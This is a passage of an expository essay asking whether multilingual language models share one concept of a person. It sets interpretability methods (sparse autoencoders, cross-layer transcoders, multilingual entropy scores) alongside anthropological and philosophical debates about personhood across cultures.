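# Shared Multilingual Representations in Language Models as Evidence about the Concept of a Person

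## What would it mean for a language model to have one concept of a person?

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text, and developers usually train a single model on text in many languages. Researchers have found that a model uses many of the same internal components for the same meaning in different languages. If someone asks a model the same question in French and in Chinese, much of its internal activity is alike. The differences are mostly near the beginning of its processing, where it reads French or Chinese words, and near the end, where it produces them.

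The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 components they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, asks whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or share a common core. It presents the overlap as evidence for "a kind of conceptual universality".

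"Small" is an easy case because French and Chinese speakers agree on what it means, but people disagree, within and between cultures, about whether foetuses, ancestors, animals, rivers and companies are persons. So if a model used the same components for "person" in every language, the reason would be unclear. All languages might express one concept, or the model might have averaged several different ideas, or learned the English idea and applied it everywhere. Most of the evidence so far concerns other things, such as opposites and grammar, and how much of it applies to persons is an open question.

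### Tokens, layers and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. It receives a sequence of tokens and produces new ones one at a time. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small research model and many more in a commercial one. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Some parts of a layer process the information at each token separately, while the attention parts move information between tokens. By the middle of the stack, the activation for the last word of a sentence can reflect much of what came before it.

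The single numbers in the list are hard to interpret. Each artificial neuron in a model typically does several unrelated jobs, and Lindsey and colleagues report the common explanation that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiply each number by its weight, add up the results, and the total shows how far the activation points that way. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, use a standard form of this sum:

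strength of the feature = max(0, w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w the set of weights and b a constant. If the sum is below zero, the feature is off. A feature is a direction that responds to one recognisable property of the text, though Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion "remains fuzzy".

One of their examples shows that a feature can represent more than a word. They prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt didn't include the word "Texas", but features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

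Such features form during training, without anyone programming them in, as the model adjusts its weights to predict text better. What a model can learn about persons therefore depends on what people have written about them, and English often makes up by far the largest share of that text. Harrasse and colleagues reproduced this imbalance on a small scale. In their most English-heavy mixture, English made up 90% of the text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese made up 2.5% each; in the balanced mixture, each of the five languages made up 20%.

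A model has limited capacity, and one feature that serves five languages uses less of it than five features that serve one each. Some sharing would probably arise from this limit alone, even between languages whose speakers meant slightly different things by corresponding words.

### Four meanings of "person"

The English word "person" covers several ideas that a model could represent separately. The sense that matters most here is a being with the standing that a community gives to persons. Charles Taylor, in *The concept of a person* (1985, online 2012), observes that when the word means more than "human being", it is used mainly in moral and legal talk. A person in this sense is a being with a certain moral status, or a bearer of rights. A human being is a member of a biological kind, and an agent is anything that acts for goals. Grammatical person is the difference between "I", "you"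 and "she", which French verbs often mark in their endings and Chinese verbs do not.

A company is a person in some senses but not in others. The law of most countries treats it as a person that can own land, sign contracts and be sued. It has goals, or its managers have them on its behalf, so many people would call it an agent, but it is not a human being. The pronoun used for it depends on who is writing, since a company calls itself "we" in its letters and journalists call it "it".

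A newborn is human, and United States federal law counts every infant born alive as a person, but she does little that counts as acting for a goal and will not say "I" for a couple of years. A dog acts for goals but is not human, and most legal systems treat it as property. Its owner still calls it "he" or "she" and talks to it as "you".

Such cases matter because in most ordinary text the four ideas apply to the same beings. The persons in a novel are nearly all human, they act for goals, and the narrator refers to them as "he", "she" or "I". On text like that, a feature that responds to human beings would look the same as a feature that responds to persons, and so might a feature for whatever can be the subject of "decided". To tell which one she has found, a researcher needs sentences about companies, newborns, dogs and other things to which only some of the four ideas apply.

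### Concept and conception

Philosophers distinguish a concept from conceptions of it, which are views of what the concept involves. Two people who argue about what makes something a person have different conceptions of a person, but they must share the concept, or they would not be arguing about the same thing.

The familiar form of the distinction comes from work on justice. In the chapter *Justice and Morality* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the idea of justice combines a constant precept, "Treat like cases alike", with a varying criterion for deciding which cases are alike. The precept is empty without the criterion, since any group of human beings will resemble each other in some respects and differ in others. Hart compares justice to the word "tall", whose standard varies with the kind of thing described, so a tall child may be the same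 height as a short man. He considers justice more complicated because people may also challenge the standard for a single kind of thing.

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, credits Hart and distinguishes the concept of justice from various conceptions of it. People with different conceptions can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons, but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. Rawls wrote that distinguishing the concept from its conceptions "settles no important questions".

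For persons, a natural candidate for the constant part is standing, meaning that a person is a being that counts in its own right. The varying part is the criterion for having that standing. Taylor gives one criterion when he writes that certain capacities underlie the moral status, as its condition. Someone who thinks that a being becomes a person through its relations with others, or simply by being human, can reject Taylor's criterion and still agree that a person counts in its own right. Hart describes the same dispute when he discusses justice. He notes that most people in the modern world, though not all, treat the capacity for thought, feeling and self-control as a crucial likeness between human beings. He also finds in Aristotle and Plato something of the older view that nature fits some human beings to be slaves.

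*Concepts, conceptions and disagreement* applies the distinction to persons. Suppose one speaker holds that a person is purely a physical body and another rejects this. Unless both use the same concept of a person, the second has not rejected what the first endorsed. The argument is good, but it assumes that the two really disagree. With speakers of distant languages, that is often in doubt, because they may instead be using two words that translators have paired for convenience.

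Researchers who study the internals of language models often call whatever a feature represents a "concept", but they mean less by the word than Hart or Rawls did. A model could have a direction that is active wherever a text mentions persons, whatever its conception of a person, or even with no real conception of one. To resemble a concept in the philosophers' sense, the direction would have to affect what the model writes about rights, blame, promises and killing.

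### Sharing a feature and agreeing about persons

Finding that a model uses the same feature for several languages does not establish which beings the feature responds to or how its activity affects the rest of the model, though it is easy to assume that it does.

The multilingual score that Harrasse and colleagues give to each feature makes the gap visible. They count the text sequences in each language on which the feature is active, turn the counts into shares p, and compute the entropy of the shares:

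H = −Σ p log p

The rescaled result runs from 0 to 1. A feature active only on Arabic text scores 0, and one active equally often in all five languages scores 1. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a feature for commas could score close to 1.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, took up a related worry about the Claude results. The overlap in active features between a text and its translation grows with the length of the text. Features for position in the text might explain this, since they would be active in both languages whatever the sentences meant. To test this, they compared the opening sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with the closing ones. The closing sentences overlapped more than the opening ones when the paragraphs were translations of each other, and less when the sentences were unrelated. This is expected if the overlap tracks content, which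 the model represents more fully as a passage goes on. The result is preliminary, and Anthropic's team asks readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. It is a reason to think that shared features are mostly about meaning, though it does not show what any particular feature means.

For persons, there is a large difference between whether languages share a feature and what the features pick out. A feature could be active on the words for "person" in French, Arabic and Chinese, and so get a perfect score for sharing, but respond only to living human beings in all three languages and leave out many persons, such as companies. Another model could have a separate feature for each language, all of which pick out exactly the same persons, including companies and newborns.

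Partial sharing is also likely. In the balanced model of Harrasse and colleagues, Arabic features linked "qalb" ("heart") to an older sense of change or transformation. The English word has no such history. Words for persons have histories too (Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask), so a shared feature could exist alongside associations that only one language has.

### Three hypotheses and four tests

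The *convergence hypothesis* is that a language model uses the same representation of persons across languages because all languages express one concept of a person. On this view, French and Chinese text contain the same pattern, and the model learns it from both.

According to the *blend hypothesis*, the shared representation is a mixture of the conceptions of a person in the training text, each weighted by how much text expresses it. The mixture might not match any community's actual view.

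The *English-dominance hypothesis* is that the shared representation is mainly the English conception of a person, applied to other languages. Harrasse and colleagues cite earlier studies that give it some initial support, in which the middle layers of models favoured English words even when the input was in another language. "The English conception" is a simplification and must itself be something of a blend, since people write English in Lagos and Delhi as well as in London, and English speakers disagree bitterly about whether foetuses and animals are persons.

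In principle, four tests could distinguish these hypotheses. In the table, "content" means which beings the representation covers and what the model infers about them.

| Test | Convergence | Blend | English dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove English from training | Sharing and content both survive | Sharing survives; content moves towards the remaining languages | The English content disappears; sharing weakens, or another large language takes over |
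| Change the mixture of languages | Content hardly changes | Content moves with the proportions | Content stays English until English loses its lead |
| Train a separate model on each language | The models' representations match | They match only where the texts agree about persons | Models without English lack the English content, so the match is poor |
| Ask about disputed cases | One answer in every language, if the conception is shared too | One intermediate answer in every language | The typical answer of English text, in every language |

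The most direct test of English dominance is to remove English, and Harrasse and colleagues did this for features in general. They trained a 12-layer model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its average multilingual score rose and fell across the layers as it did in the English-heavy models, peaking in layers 5 and 6. This counts against the idea that languages share features only because they all pass through English. The result does not test the claim about content, because the score would be the same whether or not the model's idea of a person had changed. The models are small, with about 178 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Harrasse and colleagues caution that the findings may not fully carry over to models with more than 10 billion.

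Changing the mixture of training languages is the better way to separate convergence from blending. Under both hypotheses, languages could share a concept at almost any mixture, but only a blended concept should change in content when the proportions change. Testing this would require training several models that differ only in their language shares, then asking each about the same companies, ancestors and dogs.

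Two separately trained models share no storage, so they can't match merely because sharing saves space. *The Same but Different* compares English and Chinese models, some trained on only one language, on two grammatical tasks. It reports evidence that the models use the same circuit, meaning the same arrangement of connected components. But grammar is very different from moral standing. Separate training also separates cultures less cleanly than it separates languages. French text includes a lot of translated English, so a model trained only on French would pick up some English ideas about persons.

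All three hypotheses lead us to expect a model to give the same answer about a disputed case, such as a river, in every language, so agreement between its French and Chinese answers favours none of them. The more useful evidence is which answer it gives and whose view that answer resembles. The convergence hypothesis is also weaker here than it first appears, because if languages share only the thin concept of a person as a being with standing, that concept doesn't settle whether a river has standing. A model that gave different answers in different languages would fit none of the three hypotheses in its simple form. It might have separate representations, or a shared concept with a different conception attached in each language.

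The three hypotheses can all be true. All languages might share the thin concept of a person (convergence), while a model's conception of which beings are persons is a mixture (blending) that comes mostly from English (English dominance). Existing results on other concepts also fit more than one hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku has genuinely multilingual features but that English is its default output. Harrasse and colleagues found shared layers without any English, but allow that English-heavy models may align preferentially with English. How far a blended conception of persons would differ from a single shared one depends on how much human communities disagree about persons.

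## Do human cultures and languages share a concept of a person?

To represent persons as people do, a model would have to count the same beings as persons and make the same inferences about them, such as that they can make promises or that killing them is wrong. One representation could do this for every language only if the speakers of those languages agree. If Ojibwa hunters and French lawyers count different beings as persons and recognize different duties toward them, no single representation can match both.

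Anthropologists have argued for most of a century about whether human cultures share a concept of a person. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing separate questions, such as whether everyone feels like a separate individual, what a society teaches about the self, and which beings have the standing of persons.

### Names, roles and the word "I"

The classic argument that cultures differ in their concept of a person comes from *A Category of the human mind*, a lecture that the French sociologist Marcel Mauss gave in 1938. Mauss argued that the idea of a person, which most people take to be innate, formed slowly over many centuries and took different forms in different societies. He was writing about the notion of the self that people form and express in their law, religion and customs. He did not claim that any tribe lacked a way of saying "I", and he thought that every human being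 who ever lived has been aware of their own body and individuality.

Mauss began with the Zuni, a Pueblo people of the American Southwest. Each Zuni clan had a limited stock of names for its children, and the names referred to parts or attributes of the clan's totem animal. The part determined the bearer's rank. For example, a name from the animal's right arm or leg came first in honour, and one from the tail came sixth. Mauss concluded that the clan consisted of roles, which living members took over from the dead and would pass on to their descendants.

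Carrithers, Collins and Lukes (1985), in *The Category of the Person*, summarise the next stages in Mauss's history of the concept. He thought the Romans turned the role, or mask, into a legal person with general rights and duties, and that Christianity added a conscience and an inner life. He ended with the German philosophers Kant and Fichte, who made individual consciousness the basis of morality and then of knowledge.

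Mauss's history is a sketch. He had fifty-five minutes to present it, he ranked societies by how close they came to modern Europe, and later scholars have disputed the Roman step. His distinction between the sense of self and the concept of a person has lasted better. Every language may well have a way to say "I", but a speaker can say it without any particular view of who has rights. If a model used one feature for "I", "je" and "wǒ", it would therefore have a shared representation of grammatical person, but this would be almost no evidence about its moral concept of a person.

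### Is the Western idea of a person peculiar?

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz accepted that every social group has some recognisable concept of a person. He thought that all peoples distinguish a human individual from a rock, an animal, a rainstorm or a god. But Geertz (1974) argued in *From the Native's Point of View* that these concepts vary sharply. Westerners think of a person as a bounded, unique centre of awareness and action, separate from other such centres and from society. He called this "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures".

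Geertz's evidence came from three places where he had done fieldwork. In Bali, parents name their children "first-born", "second-born", "third-born" and "fourth-born", then start again with "first-born" for the fifth. Because the names repeat and the count includes stillborn children, a name is a poor guide to where someone comes in the family. Geertz thought these names and the many Balinese titles expressed a view of people as temporary occupants of permanent positions. The Balinese also have *lek*, which he translates as something like stage fright, a fear that the individual will show through and spoil the performance.

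People in the Moroccan town of Sefrou identified each other by a *nisba*, an adjective of origin or affiliation that depended on who was using it. Geertz knew a man whose workmates in Fez called him Sefroui, after the town. In Sefrou, people from outside his tribe called him Yazghi, after the tribe, and most people within the tribe called him by the name of his branch. In Java, the important contrast was between inner feeling and outward behaviour, and a civilised person had to make both smooth. Geertz describes a young man whose wife had just died. He greeted visitors with a fixed smile and formally apologised for her absence.

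Spiro (1993), in *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar" within the Context of the World Cultures?*, objected that anthropologists had studied the self in only a small fraction of societies, so nobody could justifiably call the Western idea unusual. The word "peculiar" also suggests that there is one Western type and a single other type everywhere else. That objection applies more to the psychologists who later quoted Geertz than to Geertz himself, who insisted that his three cases differed from each other as dramatically as they differed from the West.

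Spiro's criticism of Geertz's method is more damaging. Geertz had inferred how people see themselves from the names and titles they use for one another. Spiro remarked that Americans also identify people as assistant professors of anthropology or Park Avenue doctors, and nobody concludes that these people lack a sense of having their own lives. He also used *lek* against Geertz, arguing that a Balinese man who fears his individual personality will break through must have one and must know that he does.

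Spiro had once made the same mistake. He went to Burma to study how people lived with a belief in *anatta*, the Theravada Buddhist doctrine that there is no permanent self or soul. Within a few months he found that the villagers did not believe it. They felt that they had selves, and they wanted a better rebirth. They asked why they should bother with good deeds if somebody else was going to enjoy the rewards.

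This problem is especially serious for conclusions drawn from language models, because the models learn from text. There are many scriptures and commentaries on *anatta*, but the opinions of Burmese villagers reached print mainly because an anthropologist wrote them down in English. A model could therefore closely match the Buddhist texts while misrepresenting what most Buddhists believe.

Experiments have not settled the question either. Richard Shweder and Edmund Bourne asked people in Chicago and in Orissa, eastern India, to describe close acquaintances. Spiro reports that about 72% of the Chicago descriptions left out the social context ("he is a good person" rather than "he supports his mother"), against about 50% in Orissa. A later study in Chico, California, found 57% among people over 50. The two American groups thus differed more from each other than the older Californians did from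 the Indians, although the studies chose and instructed their subjects differently.

Geertz and Spiro mostly disagree about what persons are like, or how persons see themselves. Neither suggests that the Balinese or the Burmese doubt that their neighbours are persons. A study of the Ojibwa raises the further question of whether all persons are human.

### Persons who are not human

The anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell, who worked among the Ojibwa of the Berens River in Canada, coined the phrase "other-than-human persons" in *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960, online 2014) for beings such as the sun, the four winds and the Thunder Birds. The Ojibwa called these beings "our grandfathers", and he argued that this was more than a figure of speech. A human grandfather gave a child a name and a blessing, and could impose a taboo in return, and the other-than-human grandfathers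 also gave blessings, in dreams, and imposed taboos.

An Ojibwa man was sitting in a tent with an elderly couple during a thunderstorm. After a clap of thunder, the old man asked his wife whether she had heard what was said, and she replied that she hadn't caught it. Hallowell gives the story weight because the exchange was so casual. The old man reacted to the thunder as he would have reacted to a person who had spoken unclearly.

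On this view, something is a person because it has an enduring inner part, or soul, with an outward form that can change. Memory, will and speech belong to the inner part. A person need not look human, and Thunder Birds can take the form of birds or people. Persons differ greatly in power, and human beings generally have less of it than the grandfathers. Hallowell also found that the standards for what human beings owed each other applied between human beings and other-than-human persons. "Person" in his sense therefore includes something like moral standing.

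Ojibwa grammar divides nouns into animate and inanimate, but the animate class does not match the Ojibwa concept of a person. Stones, kettles, pipes and some trees are grammatically animate. Yet when Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive, the man thought for a long while and answered, "No! But some are." Speakers did not believe that stones in general are alive, but they allowed that experience might show a particular stone to be unusual. Ordinary animals are also grammatically animate, and Hallowell did not count them all as persons. A model feature that responded to the animate class would therefore respond to kettles as well as Thunder Birds.

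Hallowell's category is partly his own reconstruction from kinship terms, myths and conduct, and he says that the Ojibwa had not formulated it abstractly. He also notes that Western culture recognises supernatural persons, which makes the contrast with the West less sharp. A Christian who prays, for example, is talking to someone who is not a human being. Hallowell was criticising the habit in psychology and social science of defining persons as human.

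His findings also show a limit of Geertz's claim that all peoples distinguish a human individual from an animal or a god. The Ojibwa do have a word for human beings, *anicinabek*, but they count some beings outside that group as persons. Geertz's universal concept may therefore be that of a human being, while the concept of a person covers more beings in some places than in others.

### Can someone fail to become a person?

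The concept may also be narrower than "human being". The Nigerian-born philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in African thought the community makes someone a person, not rationality, will or memory alone. On his view, a newborn is human but not yet a person, and some humans never become persons. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* connects his view with the southern African saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons".

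A recent book by Oritsegbubemi Oyowe develops the idea. Blog of the APA's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Personhood* (2024), a review of the book, lists its three conditions for being a person. A person must be human, have the capacities for moral life, and have gone through "social incorporation", in which the individual meets certain obligations and the community grants personhood through its customs and rites. The reviewer fairly objects that Oyowe says little about what this incorporation requires, although the theory depends on it.

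Menkiti based his view partly on the fact that English speakers often call a baby "it", which he took as a sign that babies are not yet persons. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye found it odd to draw conclusions about African thought from English grammar. Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, points out that Akan, a language of Ghana, uses the same pronoun for a man, a woman, a child and a dog, and a different one for a book. In the Ga-Dangme languages, one pronoun covers everything, including stones. Since Akan pronouns do not distinguish elders from babies, the argument from pronouns fails.

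Menkiti also argued from funerals, since communities hold elaborate ceremonies for old people and mourn children with little ceremony. Gyekye answers that some old people get poor funerals too, depending on what they achieved and how much others respected them. The Akan limit mourning for a child for reasons unrelated to its standing as a person. They believe that too much grief will make the mother infertile or drive the child too far away to be reborn.

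The Akan do, however, say of a cruel or selfish man that he is not a person (*onnye nipa*), and of an admirable one that he is a real person. This usage seems to support Menkiti's view strongly, but Gyekye replies that these are moral judgements. The speaker assumes that the cruel man is a person and complains that he does not behave like one. On Gyekye's account, a man can fail to achieve social status but still keeps his dignity, because every person is, in the words of an Akan maxim, a child of God. Gyekye counts infants as persons because, unlike colts, they have the potential to become moral agents. He concedes that the community makes people who they are, but only partly.

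Both sides rely heavily on sayings and customs, and neither systematically shows how communities treat people who "fail", which would be the best evidence. If a community lets others harm such people more freely or break promises to them, then they lack some of the standing of a person. If it merely thinks badly of them, Gyekye is right. Some of Menkiti's defenders say that he was making a social and moral claim that critics mistook for a metaphysical one, which would bring his view closer to Gyekye's.

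The disagreement also exists within the Akan tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes a debate between Gyekye and another Ghanaian philosopher, Kwasi Wiredu, and notes that personhood comes in degrees in the Akan conception. So there isn't one Akan view for a model to reproduce. Akan training text would use *onipa* (person) both to classify people and to praise them, and a model's feature for the word could easily mix the two uses.

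### Evidence for a common core

Linguists have made the strongest claims for a shared concept of a person. Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard hold that all languages share about 65 simple meanings, which they call semantic primes, and that people can explain every other meaning in terms of these. The primes include SOMEONE and PEOPLE, as well as I, YOU and SOMETHING.

A meaning qualifies as a prime only if it cannot be defined in simpler words. Researchers then look in a wide range of languages for a word, part of a word or set phrase that expresses it. They check each candidate in simple sentences that should be possible in any language, such as "someone did something bad". Words and primes need not match one to one. English uses both "someone" and "who" for a single prime, and in other languages the word for SOMEONE may also have other meanings.

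The two primes, PEOPLE and SOMEONE, fit the anthropology surprisingly well. PEOPLE refers only to human beings, but SOMEONE can also refer to nonhuman beings, and Wierzbicka explains the Christian God as someone who is not one of the people. Thunder Birds could be someone in the same sense. If she and Goddard are right, Geertz's universal and Hallowell's wider category both rest on meanings that every language can express.

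Critics object that the test is too easy to pass, because an analyst who may set aside a word's other meanings and accept phrases and parts of words will usually find something that fits. Researchers have also tested the list closely in only a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson argue more generally in *The Myth of Language Universals* (2009) that very few features occur in every language. SOMEONE seems one of the safer primes, since it is hard to imagine a community that never asks who did something. But it is a thin idea, since knowing that someone did something doesn't establish whether they have rights.

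Grammar provides another kind of evidence, since many languages treat nouns for humans, animals and things differently, a distinction known as animacy. *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio et al., 2025) examined this distinction in 11 languages from five families. Nouns for more animate beings were more likely to name the one who acts and to come early in the clause, but they were not always more likely to be the grammatical subject. Personal pronouns, which linguists usually place at the top of the animacy scale, followed a different pattern.

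The tendencies are real, but they probably reflect what people talk about, which is mostly people doing things. They concern agents more than persons, and a company or a wolf can also be an agent. The researchers also used multilingual language models to sort the nouns into classes. This method is sensible, but it means the result is not fully independent evidence for checking such models.

For *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children in five cultures* (2021), Kara Weisman and colleagues questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They asked simple, direct questions about the minds of humans, animals and other things, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. They then looked for abilities that people tended to grant or deny together.

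In all five places, among both adults and children, abilities such as remembering formed a cluster separate from bodily sensations such as hunger. So people in very different cultures seem to distinguish mind from body in roughly the same way. They differed over social and emotional abilities such as love, which clustered with the body in some groups, with the mind in others, and formed a third cluster in others.

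This is the most useful evidence for a common core in the concept of a person, because many conceptions of a person rest on mental abilities. But it doesn't show that people agree on which beings are persons, since someone can agree that a dog feels love and remembers its owner and still deny that it is a person. The study also found the most variation in the abilities that matter most in relations with others, and a view like Menkiti's depends on those relations.

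### One concept or several?

Philosophers can describe this mixture of agreement and disagreement in at least three ways. The simplest is that communities share one thin concept of a person but have different conceptions of it. Gyekye's reply to Menkiti fits this description. He responds to Menkiti's arguments about pronouns and funerals and concludes that Menkiti is mistaken about what makes someone a person, so he assumes that they both mean the same thing by "person".

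The British philosopher W. B. Gallie offered another account in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), arguing that some concepts, such as art and democracy, involve genuine disputes that no argument can end. Such a concept is a term of praise for something complex, and people can reasonably weigh its parts differently. Gallie added that the rivals must look back to the same original example and know that others contest their use of the word.

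"Person" meets some of these conditions, especially in arguments about abortion or animals, where both sides know what they are disagreeing about. It meets them less well when we compare distant cultures. An Ojibwa elder and a Roman jurist were not competing to carry on the same tradition, and neither had heard of the other. Both might have started from an ordinary adult neighbour as their example of a person, but that link is much looser than the one Gallie had in mind.

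The remaining possibility is that there are several concepts, and translators have paired the words because they had no better match. Hallowell's procedure shows how this could happen. He needed an English word for a class that included both the sun and his informants' relatives, and he chose "person" because it was the closest.

Which description is right depends on what makes two concepts the same. On one view, they are the same if they refer to the same things, even if people are sometimes mistaken about what those things are. People who called whales fish had our concept of a fish and were wrong about whales. This view works well where there is a natural boundary, as there is in biology for fish, but it is disputed whether anything sets a boundary for persons. If nothing does, what the word refers to must depend on how a community uses it, and communities that draw the line differently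 have different concepts.

The other answer is that two concepts are the same if people draw the same inferences with them. These include both the reasons someone has for calling a being a person and the conclusions they then draw about it. But it is hard to say which inferences have to match. If all of them do, two sisters who disagree about whether companies have rights have different concepts of a person, so they are talking about different things rather than disagreeing. If only the central inferences have to match, someone has to decide which ones are central.

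### The case of the bear

An Ojibwa hunter named Birchstick told Hallowell that he had shot at a bear from about thirty yards, missed, and had no time to reload. The bear reared up and began to bite his gun. Birchstick remembered his father's advice that a bear always understands what you tell him. He told the bear to go away if it wanted to live, and it let go of the gun and left. Hunters who found bears in their dens in spring asked them to come out and be killed, and apologised to them.

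The test of reference suggests that Birchstick and a typical English speaker have different concepts of a person, since Birchstick treats the bear as a person and the English speaker does not. But if persons are in fact beings with understanding and a will, both words may refer to those beings. On this reading, the two share one concept, and one of them is mistaken about bears. An English speaker who became convinced that bears understood every word might start to call them persons too.

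The test of inference gives a more mixed result. Both men would conclude that a person understands what others say, can choose to go away, and deserves an apology if injured. But most English speakers would conclude that nobody may hunt a person for food, and the Ojibwa killed and ate bears. The two men share a concept of a person if being able to talk to someone is central to it, but not if the prohibition on hunting is.

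Hallowell says that hunters acted "as if" bears were persons and that bears have "person attributes". These are weaker claims than he makes about Thunder Birds, so the Ojibwa may have thought of bears as persons in only some respects. A yes-or-no test would then miss this.

A language model could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Its feature for persons might be active on bears in Ojibwa stories but not on bears in English hunting magazines, so it would pick out different things in the two languages. Or the feature might be active on the talking bear in both languages, but the model might then write about an apology in one and a murder in the other.

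## How are language-independent features found, and what do they cover?

To check whether a model's feature for persons is active on text about bears, a researcher first has to find that feature, and a model's features aren't labeled. An activation in a mid-sized model is a list of about 4,000 numbers, and the feature could be any weighted sum of them. Some researchers train a second network to break activations into features, then look at the text on which each feature is active. Others copy activations from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes.

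### Breaking an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It begins by using the formula given earlier to compute a strength, f_i, for each feature i in the dictionary. The dictionary usually holds many more features than the activation has numbers, but a well-trained SAE gives almost all of them a strength of zero on any one token. It then rebuilds the activation, h, from the few that remain:

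ĥ = c + Σ f_i v_i

Here v_i is the direction that feature i contributes, and c is another constant. Suppose only two features are on, one for French text with strength 2 and one for smallness with strength 5. The rebuilt activation is c, plus twice the French direction, plus five times the smallness direction. It won't match the original exactly, and the difference is the SAE's error.

Nobody chooses the features in advance. In the standard method, training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

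‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error. The second grows with the number and strength of the active features, so training pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation accurately with few features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction. The second term also distorts the reconstruction by weakening useful features. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, reduce this problem with a "gated" SAE, which computes separately which features are active and how strong each one is.

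After training, researchers read the passages where a feature is active and give it a label such as "smallness". The label is their interpretation and can be wrong if the passages are too similar.

The method first worked on small models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, by training SAEs with up to 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. A 2026 version with the same title (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues) describes the features as multilingual and as responding to images as well as text. This work established that a large model has multilingual features, but not what the model does with them.

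The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on 250 million tokens from The Pile, a mainly English collection, and then checked that the SAEs could also reconstruct activations from text in other languages. However, good average reconstruction can hide gaps. If a model had a distinct representation of the Ojibwa "grandfathers", an SAE trained on almost no text about them might have no feature for it, leaving that information in the reconstruction error. Anyone who looked only at the features would then overestimate how uniform the model's concept of a person is.

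### Following features from layer to layer

An SAE describes the contents of one layer but not how the model got there. A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, goes further by imitating part of the model's computation, namely the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Its features read the input to that part in one layer and help to predict the output in the same layer and all later ones. In the equations that Harrasse and colleagues use, slightly simplified here, the predicted output of layer k is

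m̂_k = Σ V_{j→k} z_j + b_k, summed over all layers j up to k

where z_j is the list of feature strengths in layer j, and V_{j→k} is a table of numbers that sets how much each of those features contributes to layer k. A smallness feature in layer 3 can therefore contribute directly to layer 10. With a separate SAE for each layer, the researcher would probably find a smallness feature in every layer between and have to work out how they were connected.

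Because the contributions add together, researchers can calculate how much one feature raises or lowers another on a given text. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as lines. A full graph is too large to read, so Harrasse and colleagues keep only the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the next token, and the connections that account for 95% of the remaining influence.

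A CLT still only approximates the model. It doesn't explain attention, so researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and treat them as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues built a CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. They therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

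### Scoring how multilingual a feature is

Once researchers have a dictionary of features, they need a way to pick out the multilingual ones. One way is the entropy score of Harrasse and colleagues, introduced earlier. To compute it, they cut text into sequences of 16 tokens and count a feature as active on a sequence if it is active on at least one token. They do this for the 100 sequences on which the feature is strongest, and again for a sample of 600,000 sequences balanced over five languages. The score is the entropy of the shares divided by its largest possible value, which for five languages is log 5:

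score = (−Σ p log p) / log 5

Suppose that 30% of a feature's active sequences are in English, 25% in German, 20% in French, 15% in Arabic and 10% in Chinese. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 1.54. Dividing it by log 5, which is about 1.61, gives a score of 0.96. If 96% of the sequences are in English and 1% in each of the other languages, the entropy is 0.22 and the score is 0.14.

| Shares over five languages | Score |
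|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 1.00 |
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10% | 0.96 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0% | 0.43 |
| 96, 1, 1, 1, 1% | 0.14 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0% | 0.00 |

A feature can score almost 1 even if it is active much more often in some languages than in others. The one in the second row, for example, is active three times as often in English as in Chinese. The score also doesn't depend on which languages share the feature. A feature that is active equally in French and German gets 0.43, as does one that is active equally in French and Chinese, although the French and Chinese feature would be much more surprising.

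For the concept of a person, the larger problem is still that the score doesn't measure meaning. A feature could respond to companies in English text, saints in French text and dead ancestors in Chinese text. If it were active equally often in each language, it would score high, and nobody would discover the difference without reading the passages.

The score is more useful for comparing layers. Harrasse and colleagues averaged it over the features in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active often. The average peaks in the middle layers of their 12-layer models and of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In their 4-layer models, all the layers score about the same. A model may need a certain depth before it handles meaning separately from reading and writing a language.

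### Swapping the parts of a question

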